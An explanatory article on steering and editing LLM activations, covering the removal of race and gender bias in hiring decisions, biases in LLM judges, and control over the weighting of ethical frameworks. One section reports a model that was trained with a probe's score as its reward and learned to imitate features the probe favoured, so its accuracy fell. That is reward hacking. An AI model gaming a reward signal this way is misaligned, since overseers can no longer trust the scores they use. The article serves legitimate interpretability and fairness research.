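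Deleting these details too could discard information relevant to the job. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that membership of a robotics club may indicate technical interest. Technical interest is unlikely to explain the whole ranking of the groups, because the ranking was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. In a separate test, the versions differed only in the languages they stated, and no job advertisement required a particular language. The Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested.

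### Two ways to edit the activations

An edit to the activations can leave the résumé intact. Let u be the direction for race, scaled to length 1. The projection h · u is then a single number that measures how far the activation h lies along that direction. The simplest edit, often called *ablation*, sets this number to zero:

h' = h − (h · u)u

*Affine concept editing* instead sets it to a chosen value b:

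h' = h − (h · u − b)u

Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint between the two groups' average projections:

b = (m₁ + m₂) / 2

Suppose the average projection is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, so the midpoint b is 2, and a new applicant's projection is 2.8. Ablation changes it to 0, and the midpoint edit changes it to 2.8 − (2.8 − 2) = 2.

Ablation sets every applicant's value along u to 0, and the midpoint edit sets it to 2, halfway between the group averages of 3 and 1. Both edits remove the same information because they give every applicant the same value. But the later layers were trained on values around 1 to 3, and 0 lies outside that range. Ablation moves the two group averages by 3 and 1, while the midpoint edit moves each by 1. If the averages were 301 and 299, ablation would move them by about 300, and the midpoint edit would still move them by 1.

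*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), which proposed affine concept editing, similarly argues that zero is an unpredictable reference point, whereas the average activation of known examples is a known quantity. Karvonen and Marks found in preliminary tests that ablation worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suspect that Gemma-3's unusually large activations make it more sensitive.

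Karvonen and Marks computed their directions for race and gender as differences of means, then divided each component by its standard deviation before using them. This step, which they call whitening, gives less weight to parts of the activation that vary a lot for other reasons. On Gemma-3, it reduced the damage to the model's general ability.

The edit was applied at every token in every layer. Editing only one layer would probably have been less reliable, because a later attention head could have copied information about race from a token that the edit missed.

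### What the midpoint edit changed

The interview gaps still fell to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, in the tests with company descriptions, the demand for the top 10% and the college affiliations. The directions came from synthetic texts that signalled race in ways other than college affiliation, so the college result suggests that the models represent race similarly whether they infer it from a name or a college.

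Karvonen and Marks measured the cost in general ability with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They also recorded how many applicants the models accepted in the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) | Accepted before (%) | Accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
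| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

In the simple setting, where the models had shown little bias, acceptance changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the realistic setting mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. Even with a gap of 15 points, the largest they report, the favoured group's acceptance rate would have been about 61% before the edit. Afterwards the average for both groups was 67%, so the edit must have made the model more lenient towards everyone, and an employer using the edited model would interview about a quarter more people.

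MMLU also doesn't measure whether the edited model still chooses qualified applicants. A model could answer exam questions as well as before but give less weight to applicants' experience.

### Evidence since 2025

Later audits mostly find gaps in the same direction, but smaller. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.1 points. The models released since 2024 either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points. Most of these newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap for race or gender.

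These results don't contradict the gaps of up to 12 points, because Gao and colleagues used a short prompt with no culture text and no demand for the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks also found small gaps under similar conditions. Whether realistic details would bring back large gaps in the newest models is still unknown.

None of the later studies described here repeated the midpoint edit on hiring decisions. The closest test used film and book recommendations, and its results were much less encouraging. *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) gave models a user's past choices and changed only whether the prompt described the user as a man or a woman. It then projected the gender direction out of the activations in the five layers most sensitive to gender. This made the activations for men and women 3 to 8 times more similar, but the recommendations became less similar.

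The difference between two recommendation lists ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). In Qwen3-32B, the measured difference rose from 0.359 to 0.764 for films. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.400 to 0.499 for films and from 0.381 to 0.588 for books. The other three results in the comparison of interventions are estimates.

This score counts every change to a list, whether or not it follows a pattern. An edit that made the model less stable could therefore raise the score without creating a consistent preference. The interview gap of Karvonen and Marks can miss changes, because those in opposite directions cancel out. The two studies also edited different layers, so their results don't establish whether the task, the edit or the measure explains the disagreement.

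A method that reduces bias for one attribute can increase it for another. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), removing features chosen by one method reduced gender and race bias by 6 to 34%, and the model could still recognise which group a name suggested. The same method increased bias related to education by 75.5%, whereas a different method reduced it by 30.7%. *DSO* (2025) reports that existing steering methods perform poorly when the goal is equal outcomes across groups, and proposes optimising the intervention directly for that goal.

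An employer also has to know which attributes to remove. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that 29 models tended to favour women and Black applicants but penalised disabled ones. Removing race and gender from the decision would not necessarily help disabled applicants. Criteria that nobody thought to check, such as those Arcuschin and colleagues found by automated search, would need their own directions too.

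### Removal as a test of necessity

As with activation patching, researchers can test a direction for *sufficiency* and *necessity*. They add the direction to see whether it can change the verdict, and remove it to see whether the verdict depended on it.

The two tests can give different results. In the example with group averages of 3 and 1, suppose a later layer reacts to the projection only when it exceeds 10. Normal applicants' projections never get that high, so setting them all to 2 changes no verdicts. Adding 40 times the difference between the group averages would move an applicant's projection from 1 to 81 and might well reverse the verdict.

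Something similar may have happened in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary study by two Bank of England researchers. They gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. The model approved 27.1% and 27.3% respectively, and its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 10 in one direction and 12 in the other. But the researchers could change its decisions by adding 40 times the average difference in activations between paired applications to the model's activations. When they did this for 32 approved applications with White names, the model rejected nearly all of them.

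Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model retains information about race that could affect its decisions. The experiment supports that, but it doesn't show that race affects ordinary decisions. There was almost no racial gap to begin with, so removing the direction could hardly reduce it. As a control, they repeated the steering with vectors for the differences between names from the same racial group, which flipped far fewer approvals. But those vectors were much shorter, which may explain part of the contrast.

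Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found another mismatch using the résumés from Karvonen and Marks. Subtracting a direction for expertise from Llama-3-8B's activations lowered its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. Without steering, however, the applicants it rejected often scored higher on this direction than those it accepted, so the model evidently didn't hire people for scoring high on it.

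The midpoint edit is therefore better evidence that models use race than a steering experiment would be. The clearest case is Gemma-2 27B, where the edit removed most of the gap but hardly changed the acceptance rate or MMLU score, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Anyone repeating the experiment should also remove random directions as a control.

A 2026 forum post by an independent researcher proposes a routine *necessity check* for directions that developers use to monitor models. The post tests directions for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families. Nearly all the directions could detect and steer the behaviour, but removing them did not always reduce it. In Gemma-2, removing the difference-of-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 points, while removing the logistic direction lowered it. In Llama-3,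 sycophancy fell only when the difference-of-means direction was removed.

The post attributes such failures to confounds. If refused requests also tend to be longer, for example, the difference of means may mostly reflect length. The check has four steps:

1. Compute the difference of means.
2. Remove the main axis of variation within the groups, then compute the difference again.
3. If the cosine between the two directions is at least 0.80, keep the original. Otherwise use the second one.
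4. Project the chosen direction out at every token. Accept it only if the behaviour changes in the expected direction and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

On Gemma-2, the second direction reduced refusals by 17 points. Across 22 test cases, the check accepted a direction in 17 and raised an alarm in the other five. According to the post, a working direction existed in all 17 accepted cases and in none of the other five.

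That perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the author chose the 0.80 threshold using the same 22 cases. The fourth step is also the removal test, so the check can't accept a direction that fails that test. None of the cases involve hiring or lending. The most useful part of the check is that it requires testing removal.

An alarm doesn't prove that the model ignores the criterion. Another component may restore the information after the edit, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did, or the model may encode the criterion in a form that a single direction can't capture.

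### What an edit can leave behind or take away

A model can encode race even if two racial groups have the same average activation. Suppose every applicant in one group has an activation of 2 along some direction, while half of the other group have 1 and half have 3. Both averages are 2, so the difference of means is zero. A feed-forward block, which is non-linear, could still respond to the distance from 2 and treat the groups differently.

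Karvonen and Marks cite a proof that no linear classifier can recover an attribute once the two groups have identical average activations. The midpoint edit doesn't guarantee identical averages, because their whitening step tilts the direction away from the difference between the averages. Removing the tilted direction can leave part of that difference in place.

More complicated methods don't necessarily help. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compared three ways of changing the gender encoded in a text's activations, and measured the gap in how well a fixed classifier then recognised the professions of men and women. With activations from BERT, matching the average activations for the two genders gave a gap of 0.109. The paper's non-linear method gave a slightly smaller gap of 0.105, while matching both the averages and how the activations vary together gave a larger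 one of 0.154. The classifier had learned from unedited activations, and the more extensive matching seems to have disrupted what it relied on.

An edit can also remove legitimate information if its direction overlaps with that of another criterion. If the directions for gender and experience have a cosine of c, removing gender leaves 1 − c² of any difference along the experience direction, or 64% when c is 0.6. Such overlap is plausible, since Fuentes and Mueller report that changing only an applicant's demographic group also changes the expertise score. An employer could check for this by comparing how the model treats résumés with more and less experience, before and after the edit.

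Finally, interview rates can be equal across groups even when individual decisions depend on the applicant's name. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black applicants by 3.0 points, or about 720 pairs. But the two applicants received different decisions in 3,643 pairs, 15% of the total. Roughly 2,180 of these favoured the Black applicant and 1,460 the White one. An edit could make these two numbers equal, which would remove the average gap but still leave thousands of decisions dependent on the name.

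*Bias in the Tails* found this pattern in a hiring simulation. When models scored the original résumés, some racial and gender groups consistently did better than others. When the models saw only an evaluative sentence from a model-written summary, the consistent advantage disappeared, but scores for the same résumé under different names varied about twice as much. An employer who wants race to have no effect on any applicant should count all discordant pairs before and after the edit, and compare both counts with the number produced by changing names within the same group.

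## Shifting a decision towards a chosen criterion

Sometimes an engineer wants a criterion to count for more, not less. A lender, for example, might want the debt ratio to matter more than an applicant's prose style. The usual tool, a steering vector v added at strength α, changes every applicant's activation by the same amount, as if all their debts were higher. That isn't the same as giving debt more weight. Suppose the debt direction u has length 1, the average projection b is 2, and two applicants have projections of 2.8 and 1.2. Adding 1 to both gives 3.8 and 2.2, so the difference between them is still 1.6. To give debt more weight, one would have to stretch the difference:

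h' = h + (g − 1)(h · u − b)u

With g = 2, the applicants' values become 3.6 and 0.4, which doubles the difference between them. With g = 0, the formula becomes the midpoint edit of Karvonen and Marks, which removes the difference. Most steering experiments add a constant vector, so they test whether a model will behave as if a feature were present, not whether the feature can be given more weight in the decision.

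### Contrast, layer and tokens

As with probes, counterfactual pairs give a direction for the criterion, while examples sorted by the model's verdict give a push towards that verdict.

The number of examples used to compute a steering vector also matters. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger sets kept improving as the strength rose. The larger sets gave smaller average differences but steered better, probably because noise cancels out. The distance between the two groups of activations predicted success poorly, so collecting more pairs is likely to help more than searching for extreme ones.

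Middle layers are often the best place to steer. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tested 224 combinations of layer and strength for steering prose between calm and stormy seas, and the middle layers gave the most control. Steering from calm to storm was easier than the reverse, so engineers should test both directions. A vector added at the last layer may change the output word without changing the computation before it.

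The size of the intervention depends on which tokens the vector is added to. A vector added only at the last prompt token is applied once, while the same vector added at every token of a 400-token trace is applied 400 times, so equal values of α can produce very different interventions. Adding the vector at every token may also affect the words of the answer directly, as it may have in the experiments of Cox and colleagues.

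### Choosing the strength

A strength of 20 means little without the length of the activation, which varies between layers and models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore uses a relative strength:

h' = h + α‖h‖v̂

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. Adding a vector of length 20 to an activation of length 200 gives α = 0.1, a modest change, but adding it to an activation of length 20 gives α = 1, a change as large as the activation itself. Differences between models can be just as large. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, used coefficients of up to 5,000 for Gemma but only up to 500 for Qwen, whose activations were smaller.

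Too much steering can make the text incoherent. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), only 20% of Qwen3.5-27B's 313 responses passed a coherence check at a steering strength of 3, and 1% passed at 5. Some of the failed responses consisted of repeated markers or almost no text.

The damage is less obvious when the model only has to choose between two answers. *Playing Devil's Advocate* flags a steered model as degraded if its sycophancy rate falls to about 50% and its scores approach those it gets when steered with random vectors. Without that check, a fall from 90% to 50% could be mistaken for a successful reduction in sycophancy when the model is only guessing.

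Engineers should choose the steering strength on cases they don't use for the final test. *Playing Devil's Advocate* splits its questions in half and picks the strength at which the vector's effect differs most from the average effect of ten random vectors. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) searches whole-number strengths first, then steps of 0.1 around the best one, and requires an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100. It tests each combination in the first search on only five questions, so chance could easily determine which of two similar strengths scores higher.

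*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods more fairly, using binary search to find the strength at which each method reaches the same target coherence. This prevents a method from appearing more effective only because it damaged the text more.

### Seven biases in LLM judges

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, give a detailed example of these choices. They asked seven LLM judges to score answers from 1 to 10, using 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. For each answer, they wrote a favourable and an unfavourable version of seven cues that were meant to leave its content unchanged. The table shows how the cues changed the average score from Llama-3.1-8B, which was 5.84 without them:

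| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | Attributed to GPT-4 | +0.01 | Attributed to GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Length | A few extra phrases | +0.16 | Shortened text | −0.60 |
| Peer opinion | Most reviewers liked it | −0.46 | Most reviewers disliked it | −1.56 |
| Authority | Added citation | +0.02 | "Citation needed" markers | −0.79 |
| Tone | Scholarly words | +0.17 | Emotional words | −0.07 |
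| Refinement | "Carefully revised" | +0.77 | "Raw AI output" | −0.57 |
| Author's identity | LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | Known extremist | −0.94 |

Unfavourable cues generally had more influence than favourable ones, and praise from other reviewers lowered the score. All seven judges gave lower scores when the cues were unfavourable, by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 points for Qwen3-14B. When human annotators compared answers with and without the unfavourable notes on peer opinion, authority, identity and refinement, their quality ratings hardly changed, although a judge could reasonably treat reviewers' opinions as evidence of quality.

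Xu, Li and colleagues looked for a direction for each cue in the activations at the last token before the score. They kept only pairs in which the cue had moved the score at least two points the expected way. They summarised the change in activation within these pairs in three ways (the mean, a version of the mean less sensitive to outliers, and the main axis of variation). They also trained three classifiers to separate biased from unbiased activations. Cosines were at least 0.91 among the three summary vectors and among the three classifier vectors, but only 0.55 to 0.65 between the two groups.

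Counterfactual pairs usually avoid mixing the criterion with the verdict, but selecting pairs by the change in score mixes them again. In every pair used for an unfavourable cue, the version with the cue also has the lower score, so the average difference between the two versions includes the full difference between preparing a high score and preparing a low one.

### Creating the bias and undoing it

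Xu, Li and colleagues limited the steering strength by requiring that at least 93% of outputs be whole numbers from 1 to 10, and that the steered scores preserve the original ranking of answers at least as well as a comparable edit to the text. They doubled the strength until it violated one of these requirements, narrowed down the boundary by repeated halving, and then searched just below it. This took about 100 runs of the model for each combination of layer, vector and cue.

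Steering usually disrupted the judge's ranking of answers before it disrupted the output format. Averaged over the three steering methods, at least 96% of outputs remained valid at every layer examined. A steered judge can therefore return an ordinary number after it has largely stopped distinguishing good answers from bad ones, so checking the output format alone is not enough to detect the failure.

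They then added the vectors while Llama-3.1-8B scored answers without cues. The table gives the shift in the distribution of scores, measured as the average number of points by which scores must move to turn one distribution into the other:

| Cue | Cue added to the text | Best steering vector | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, unfavourable | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Peer opinion, unfavourable | 1.66 | 3.43 | 0.31 |
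| Author's identity, unfavourable | 1.45 | 2.65 | 0.28 |
| Refinement, unfavourable | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.18 |
| Length, unfavourable | 0.61 | 1.46 | 0.19 |
| Refinement, favourable | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.14 |

Random vectors of the same length had effects about 6 to 11 times weaker on average, and even the strongest of five random draws was at least 3.4 times weaker. General disturbance can't explain an effect of that size.

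However, the best vectors moved scores about twice as far as the cues in the text did, because the search selected for the largest permitted shift. To imitate the bias, one would choose the strength at which the two shifts match. For unfavourable length and favourable refinement, the best vector also preserved the ranking slightly less well than the text edit did, despite the limit set during tuning.

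A bigger problem is that five of the six best results came from the last layer and the sixth from the layer before it. At those layers, a vector that contains the difference between preparing a high and a low score should lower the score, even if it contains nothing about reviewers or citations. The comparison with random vectors doesn't rule this out, because a random direction rarely lines up with the one that separates high scores from low ones.

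Xu, Li and colleagues recognised this weakness and swapped vectors between four unfavourable cues. The wrong cue's vector still had about 40 to 45% of the right one's effect, and roughly three to four times the effect of random vectors. The vectors therefore share something, perhaps a general push towards low scores, but each also has a part specific to its cue. Results from earlier layers are more convincing evidence that steering affects the judge's processing. At layer 15, a classifier's vector for peer opinion shifted scores by 1.74 points, close to the 1.66 points from the written cue, and every output was still valid.

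Subtracting the vectors partly undid the bias. For unfavourable authority, peer opinion and refinement, it closed 52 to 62% of the gap between the biased and original scores, or 45 to 54% when the researchers estimated the vector on one part of the data and tested it on another. Asking a language model to rewrite the biased answer neutrally closed only 9 to 15%. That is a weak comparison for a note about reviewers, since deleting the note would restore the original input. Deletion requires someone to recognise the note, but the steering test also relied on information that a deployed judge wouldn't have, because Xu, Li and colleagues subtracted the vector only for answers they already knew had lost at least two points. Subtracting it for every answer would probably raise some scores that needed no correction.

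Xu, Li and colleagues claim only that the direction is sufficient to change the scores. They name path patching as a way to test whether a cue naturally affects the scores through that direction.

They also used the directions to predict failures without changing the judge. They projected each answer's activation at every layer onto the bias directions, then trained a logistic regression on these projections to predict whether the score would fall by at least one point. On three benchmarks absent from the training data, its AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o-mini, which was given only the text. A more flexible classifier beat the logistic regression on familiar benchmarks, but its AUC fell to 0.75 on the new ones, apparently because it had learned patterns specific to the familiar ones.

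The gap between 0.82 and 0.62 doesn't show that the activations contain information missing from the text, because GPT-4o-mini had no training examples, while the logistic regression had many. Several cues are fixed phrases with very different average effects, so even a classifier trained on word counts might predict many of the failures.

### Asking for a mixture of criteria

Some users may want a balance between criteria, such as 70% weight on consequences and 30% on duties. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, tried to control this balance in three older chat models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Their method first looks for places where the computations for utilitarian and deontological (duty-based) reasoning separate:

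1. Train a probe on each attention head to predict the labels in the utilitarian and deontological parts of ETHICS. Keep the heads that predict both.
2. In each layer, find the feed-forward units whose weights align with the output direction for "utilitarianism" or "deontology".
3. Call the layer a *branch point* if it has shared heads but its two sets of units differ.
4. To favour utilitarianism, recompute the units found only for deontology as if the shared heads had contributed nothing. Leave the other units unchanged.

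The third step is less selective than its name suggests, because Yuan and colleagues set the threshold so that any layer with a shared head counted unless its two sets of units were identical.

They measured the result by having the model continue a sentence that began "From a", and comparing the probabilities of the first tokens of "utilitarianism" and "deontology". The table gives the average utilitarian share in percent:

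| Model | Unedited | Edited towards utilitarianism | Edited towards deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 62.5 | 83.5 | 19.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 80.9 | 61.0 | 15.5 |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58.1 | 89.1 | 15.8 |

The utilitarian edit moved Vicuna in the wrong direction, from 80.9% to 61.0%, although Yuan and colleagues describe the model's response as milder.

For intermediate weights, they collected activations from the two edited versions of each model and extracted a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction d at every branch point. With a = d − u, the requested weights w_U and w_D determine the change at each token:

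h' = h + [log(w_D / w_U) / k − a · h] a / ‖a‖²

The constant k sets the scale and was 1 in the experiments. Suppose u = (1, 0), d = (0, 1) and h = (2, 1), and the user wants a 20% utilitarian weight. Then a = (−1, 1), a · h = −1 and log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386. Adding (1.386 + 1) / 2 = 1.193 times a to h gives h' = (0.807, 2.193). The two projections differ by 1.386, so the softmax function, which turns scores into shares, gives 20% and 80%.

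This avoids the search for a strength, because the formula moves each activation only as far as necessary and leaves it unchanged if it already has the right balance. But like the midpoint edit, the formula sets the projection on *a* to the same value for every dilemma, which erases any information along *a* about whether duties matter more in one dilemma than in another. The guarantee also covers only the projections, not the text the model then writes.

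On Llama, the text nevertheless followed the requested weights closely. The table compares the method with a prompt that states the weights, and with a version that built its directions from prompts naming each framework. All figures are average utilitarian shares in percent:

| Requested share | 100 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.8 | 82.7 | 62.1 | 51.1 | 40.7 | 16.8 | 1.2 |
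| Prompt stating the weights | 100.0 | 99.0 | 76.4 | 36.8 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Directions from explicit prompts | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 96.9 | 94.2 | 81.3 | 49.6 |

Prompting could select a single framework but was poor at setting a balance between frameworks. The last row shows how much the contrast matters, since the method there used the same layers and formula but couldn't bring the utilitarian share below about half. Over eleven requested weights, the full method's average error was 2.2 percentage points for Llama, 4.7 for Vicuna and 8.6 for Yi. Vicuna needed an extra correction because the method at first could not distinguish requests above 50% from those below it.

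These results concern the framework named in the model's output, which may not be the criterion behind its verdict. The method selects feed-forward units by their alignment with the same words used to measure its effect, so it may work partly by making those words more likely. Human readers judged that the justification matched the named framework in 81 of 100 Llama outputs and 85 of 100 Vicuna outputs, which suggests that more than the label changed. But the main measures do not record whether the verdict about who was in the wrong changed.

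An average share of 50% could come from a model that weighed duties and consequences equally in each dilemma, or from one that named one framework in half of its answers and the other in the rest. A second measure, based on the finished text, counted an answer as utilitarian or deontological only if it mentioned that framework alone, so an answer that explicitly weighed both could not count as a success.

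### Probe readings and generated text

Steering can change a probe's reading without changing what the model writes. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) reported the effects on the probe and on the text separately in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*. They asked models to reason about moral questions in four steps, and used another model to estimate how much each step relied on five ethical frameworks. The main framework changed in 55 to 58% of transitions between steps. The researchers then built steering vectors from the difference between traces that kept the same main framework and traces that switched.

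In the first test, Huang and colleagues added a vector to stored activations and read the result with the probe for that layer. At the best layer, this reduced the estimated rate of switching by 6.7% in Llama-3.3-70B and 8.9% in Qwen2.5-72B. The models wrote no new text, so later layers could not amplify or cancel the change. Choosing the best of 14 layers, with only 30 traces per layer, also tends to exaggerate the effect. Huang and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds.

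The best layers in this test were layer 6 for Llama and layer 1 for Qwen, but probes for the frameworks were most accurate at layers 63 and 17, respectively. This is a reason not to choose a steering layer by probe accuracy alone. The test doesn't establish which layer is best for steering, because it used a single vector throughout, taken from the layer where probes were most accurate, and didn't run the rest of the model.

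In the second test, they added the vectors at layers 63 and 17 while the models wrote, and measured how much more accurate the consistent traces were than the switching ones. Steering widened this gap from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but changed it from 1.3 to −0.2 points in Llama. With roughly 200 traces in one group and 300 in the other, each gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so changes this small could easily be noise. Only the steered models ran at reduced numerical precision, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge could have affected the comparison.

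A separate experiment suggests that a prompt can make a model follow a chosen criterion and still produce worse verdicts. Huang and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on 100 scenarios, either letting them choose a framework or assigning one. When the models reasoned in steps, they agreed with the benchmark's answers 60.8% of the time if they chose the framework and 53.4% if it was assigned. Without the steps, assigning the framework made almost no difference. The 53.4% is an average over all five frameworks, so one of them may still work well.

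### Training on a probe's output

Steering does not change the model's weights. An engineer could instead train the weights by using a probe's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, so that the model learns to produce activations the probe scores highly. The danger is that the probe also responds to features other than the chosen criterion, and the model can learn to produce those instead.

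*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, tested this on arithmetic puzzles with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.98. Choosing the attempt with the highest probe score out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But training the model with the probe's score as the reward lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points from one starting point and 22 from another. The model had learned to imitate features of style and structure that were associated with correct answers in the probe's training data.

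Steering along the same direction before this training had no clear effect. In a test with only 97 partly completed answers, accuracy ranged from 7 points lower to 2 points higher than with random vectors. The probe could identify correct answers, but neither steering nor training with it made the model produce more of them.

Selecting among finished attempts is safer than training on the probe's score because it doesn't change the model. Training changes both the text and the activations that the probe reads, so the probe can become inaccurate. A loan model rewarded for a high score on a debt-ratio probe might learn to repeat the debt figures in its trace without giving them more weight in its decision.

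The 25-point loss comes from one small model and one task, and one of the probe rewards that Xie and colleagues tested worked well. Their probes read the activations of a separate judge that training did not change, whereas the student project's probe read the activations of the model being trained.

Yeung and Ramaswamy avoided the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact check of the arithmetic, so that a wrong answer could not earn a high reward. This safeguard is difficult to apply to lending and hiring decisions, which have no comparable check.

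## Checking that steering changed the named criterion

Suppose an engineer instructs a model to reason as a utilitarian, turns the resulting change in its activations into a steering vector, and adds that vector while the model answers new questions. The answers now contain more utilitarian reasoning. The vector may have increased utilitarian reasoning specifically, or it may have made the model write more about ethics of every kind, including duties, in which case a "Kantian" vector would have had almost the same effect.

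The usual controls can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing steered answers with unsteered ones shows only that the vector changed something. Comparing the vector with random vectors of the same length rules out general disturbance, but random vectors don't make a model write about ethics, so the whole increase in ethical talk still counts as a success for the named vector.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a test of vectors meant to make a model perform a particular word task. In a Qwen model, the vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.544, which was larger than that of a random vector of the same length (0.175) but smaller than those of three non-random comparison vectors (0.612 to 0.665). Comparing it only with the random vector would have wrongly suggested that the steering had worked as intended. In a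 Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.824 and no comparison vector exceeded 0.085. An engineer therefore can't assume that a result from one model holds for another.

The same study also changed the answer labels. Without steering, the models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them. The vectors may therefore have favoured certain output words rather than changed how the models did the task. One could check a loan model similarly by having it write "1" for approve and "2" for reject, then swapping the numbers. A vector that shifts the decision itself towards approval should do so under both codes.

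### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, use the rival's vector as the control. They compared Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, so Xu and Sun scored the reasons in each answer and not the verdict. Their *competing-target test* has four steps:

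1. Build a vector for each framework in the same way. Xu and Sun took 64 moral dilemmas and recorded the activation at the last prompt token, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction that defined the framework. They turned the differences into a vector by averaging them, by finding their main axis, or by training a logistic classifier.
2. Add each vector while the model answers new dilemmas, and score every answer for both frameworks. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave up to two points each for using the framework's standard, applying it to the case and supporting the conclusion with it. The score is the total divided by six. Merely naming the framework earns nothing.
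3. Request each framework in the prompt as a positive control. If the prompt doesn't raise one score and lower the other, the scoring may be at fault.
4. Compare each framework's score under its own vector with its score under the rival's vector.

The last step gives the specificity. With Y_K for the Kantian score, Y_U for the utilitarian score, and v_K and v_U for the two vectors,

Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

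Spec(U) = Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)

and the test reports the average of the two.

If each vector raises its own framework's score by 0.10 and the rival's by 0.09, the specificity is only 0.01, because the rival's vector raises the same score by almost as much. Comparing each vector with unsteered answers, or with a random vector that has no effect, would show an increase of 0.10 without showing how much of it the rival's vector also produces.

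Averaging Spec(K) and Spec(U) corrects for vectors of unequal strength. Suppose the Kantian vector raises both frameworks' scores by 0.12 and the utilitarian vector raises both by 0.08, so neither raises its own framework's score more than the other's. Spec(K) is then 0.04, which could be mistaken for a small success, but Spec(U) is −0.04, so the average is correctly zero.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, so Xu and Sun also tested whether specificity was too small to be useful. They set a margin of 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point on the six-point scale. They classed a vector pair as below the margin only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval was under 1/12 and a second statistical test gave the same result. An estimate of 0.01 with an upper bound of 0.04 would meet the first condition, while the same estimate with an upper bound of 0.10 would be inconclusive.

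### Kantian and utilitarian vectors

The main experiment covered three open models and eight new dilemmas. Prompting separated the frameworks by between three quarters of a point and one point, on a scale where 1 is the maximum score. None of the 18 combinations of model, fitting method and steering strength reached the margin, and the highest upper bound was 0.05. Xu and Sun then repeated the test with the averaged vectors at the higher strength on 24 more dilemmas. The table pools all 32:

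| Model | Separation by prompting | Specificity of vectors | Upper bound | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90–0.92 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97–0.99 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

The last column gives the share of cases in which the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced the same answer word for word, a measure that doesn't depend on the scoring model. At the lower strength, about a fifth of the answers from Llama and OLMo were identical, and nearly all of these differed from the unsteered answer, so the two vectors had changed it in the same way. In Qwen, most of the identical answers matched the unsteered one, so the vectors had no effect on those answers.

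In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose to follow the policy, and its answer scored 0.83 for both the Kantian and utilitarian frameworks. When prompted to use Kantian reasoning, OLMo made the same choice, but its answer scored 1.00 for the Kantian framework and 0.00 for the utilitarian one. Neither steering vector changed either score from 0.83. A vector could have raised its own framework's score by at most 0.17, but a selective vector could still have lowered the other framework's score.

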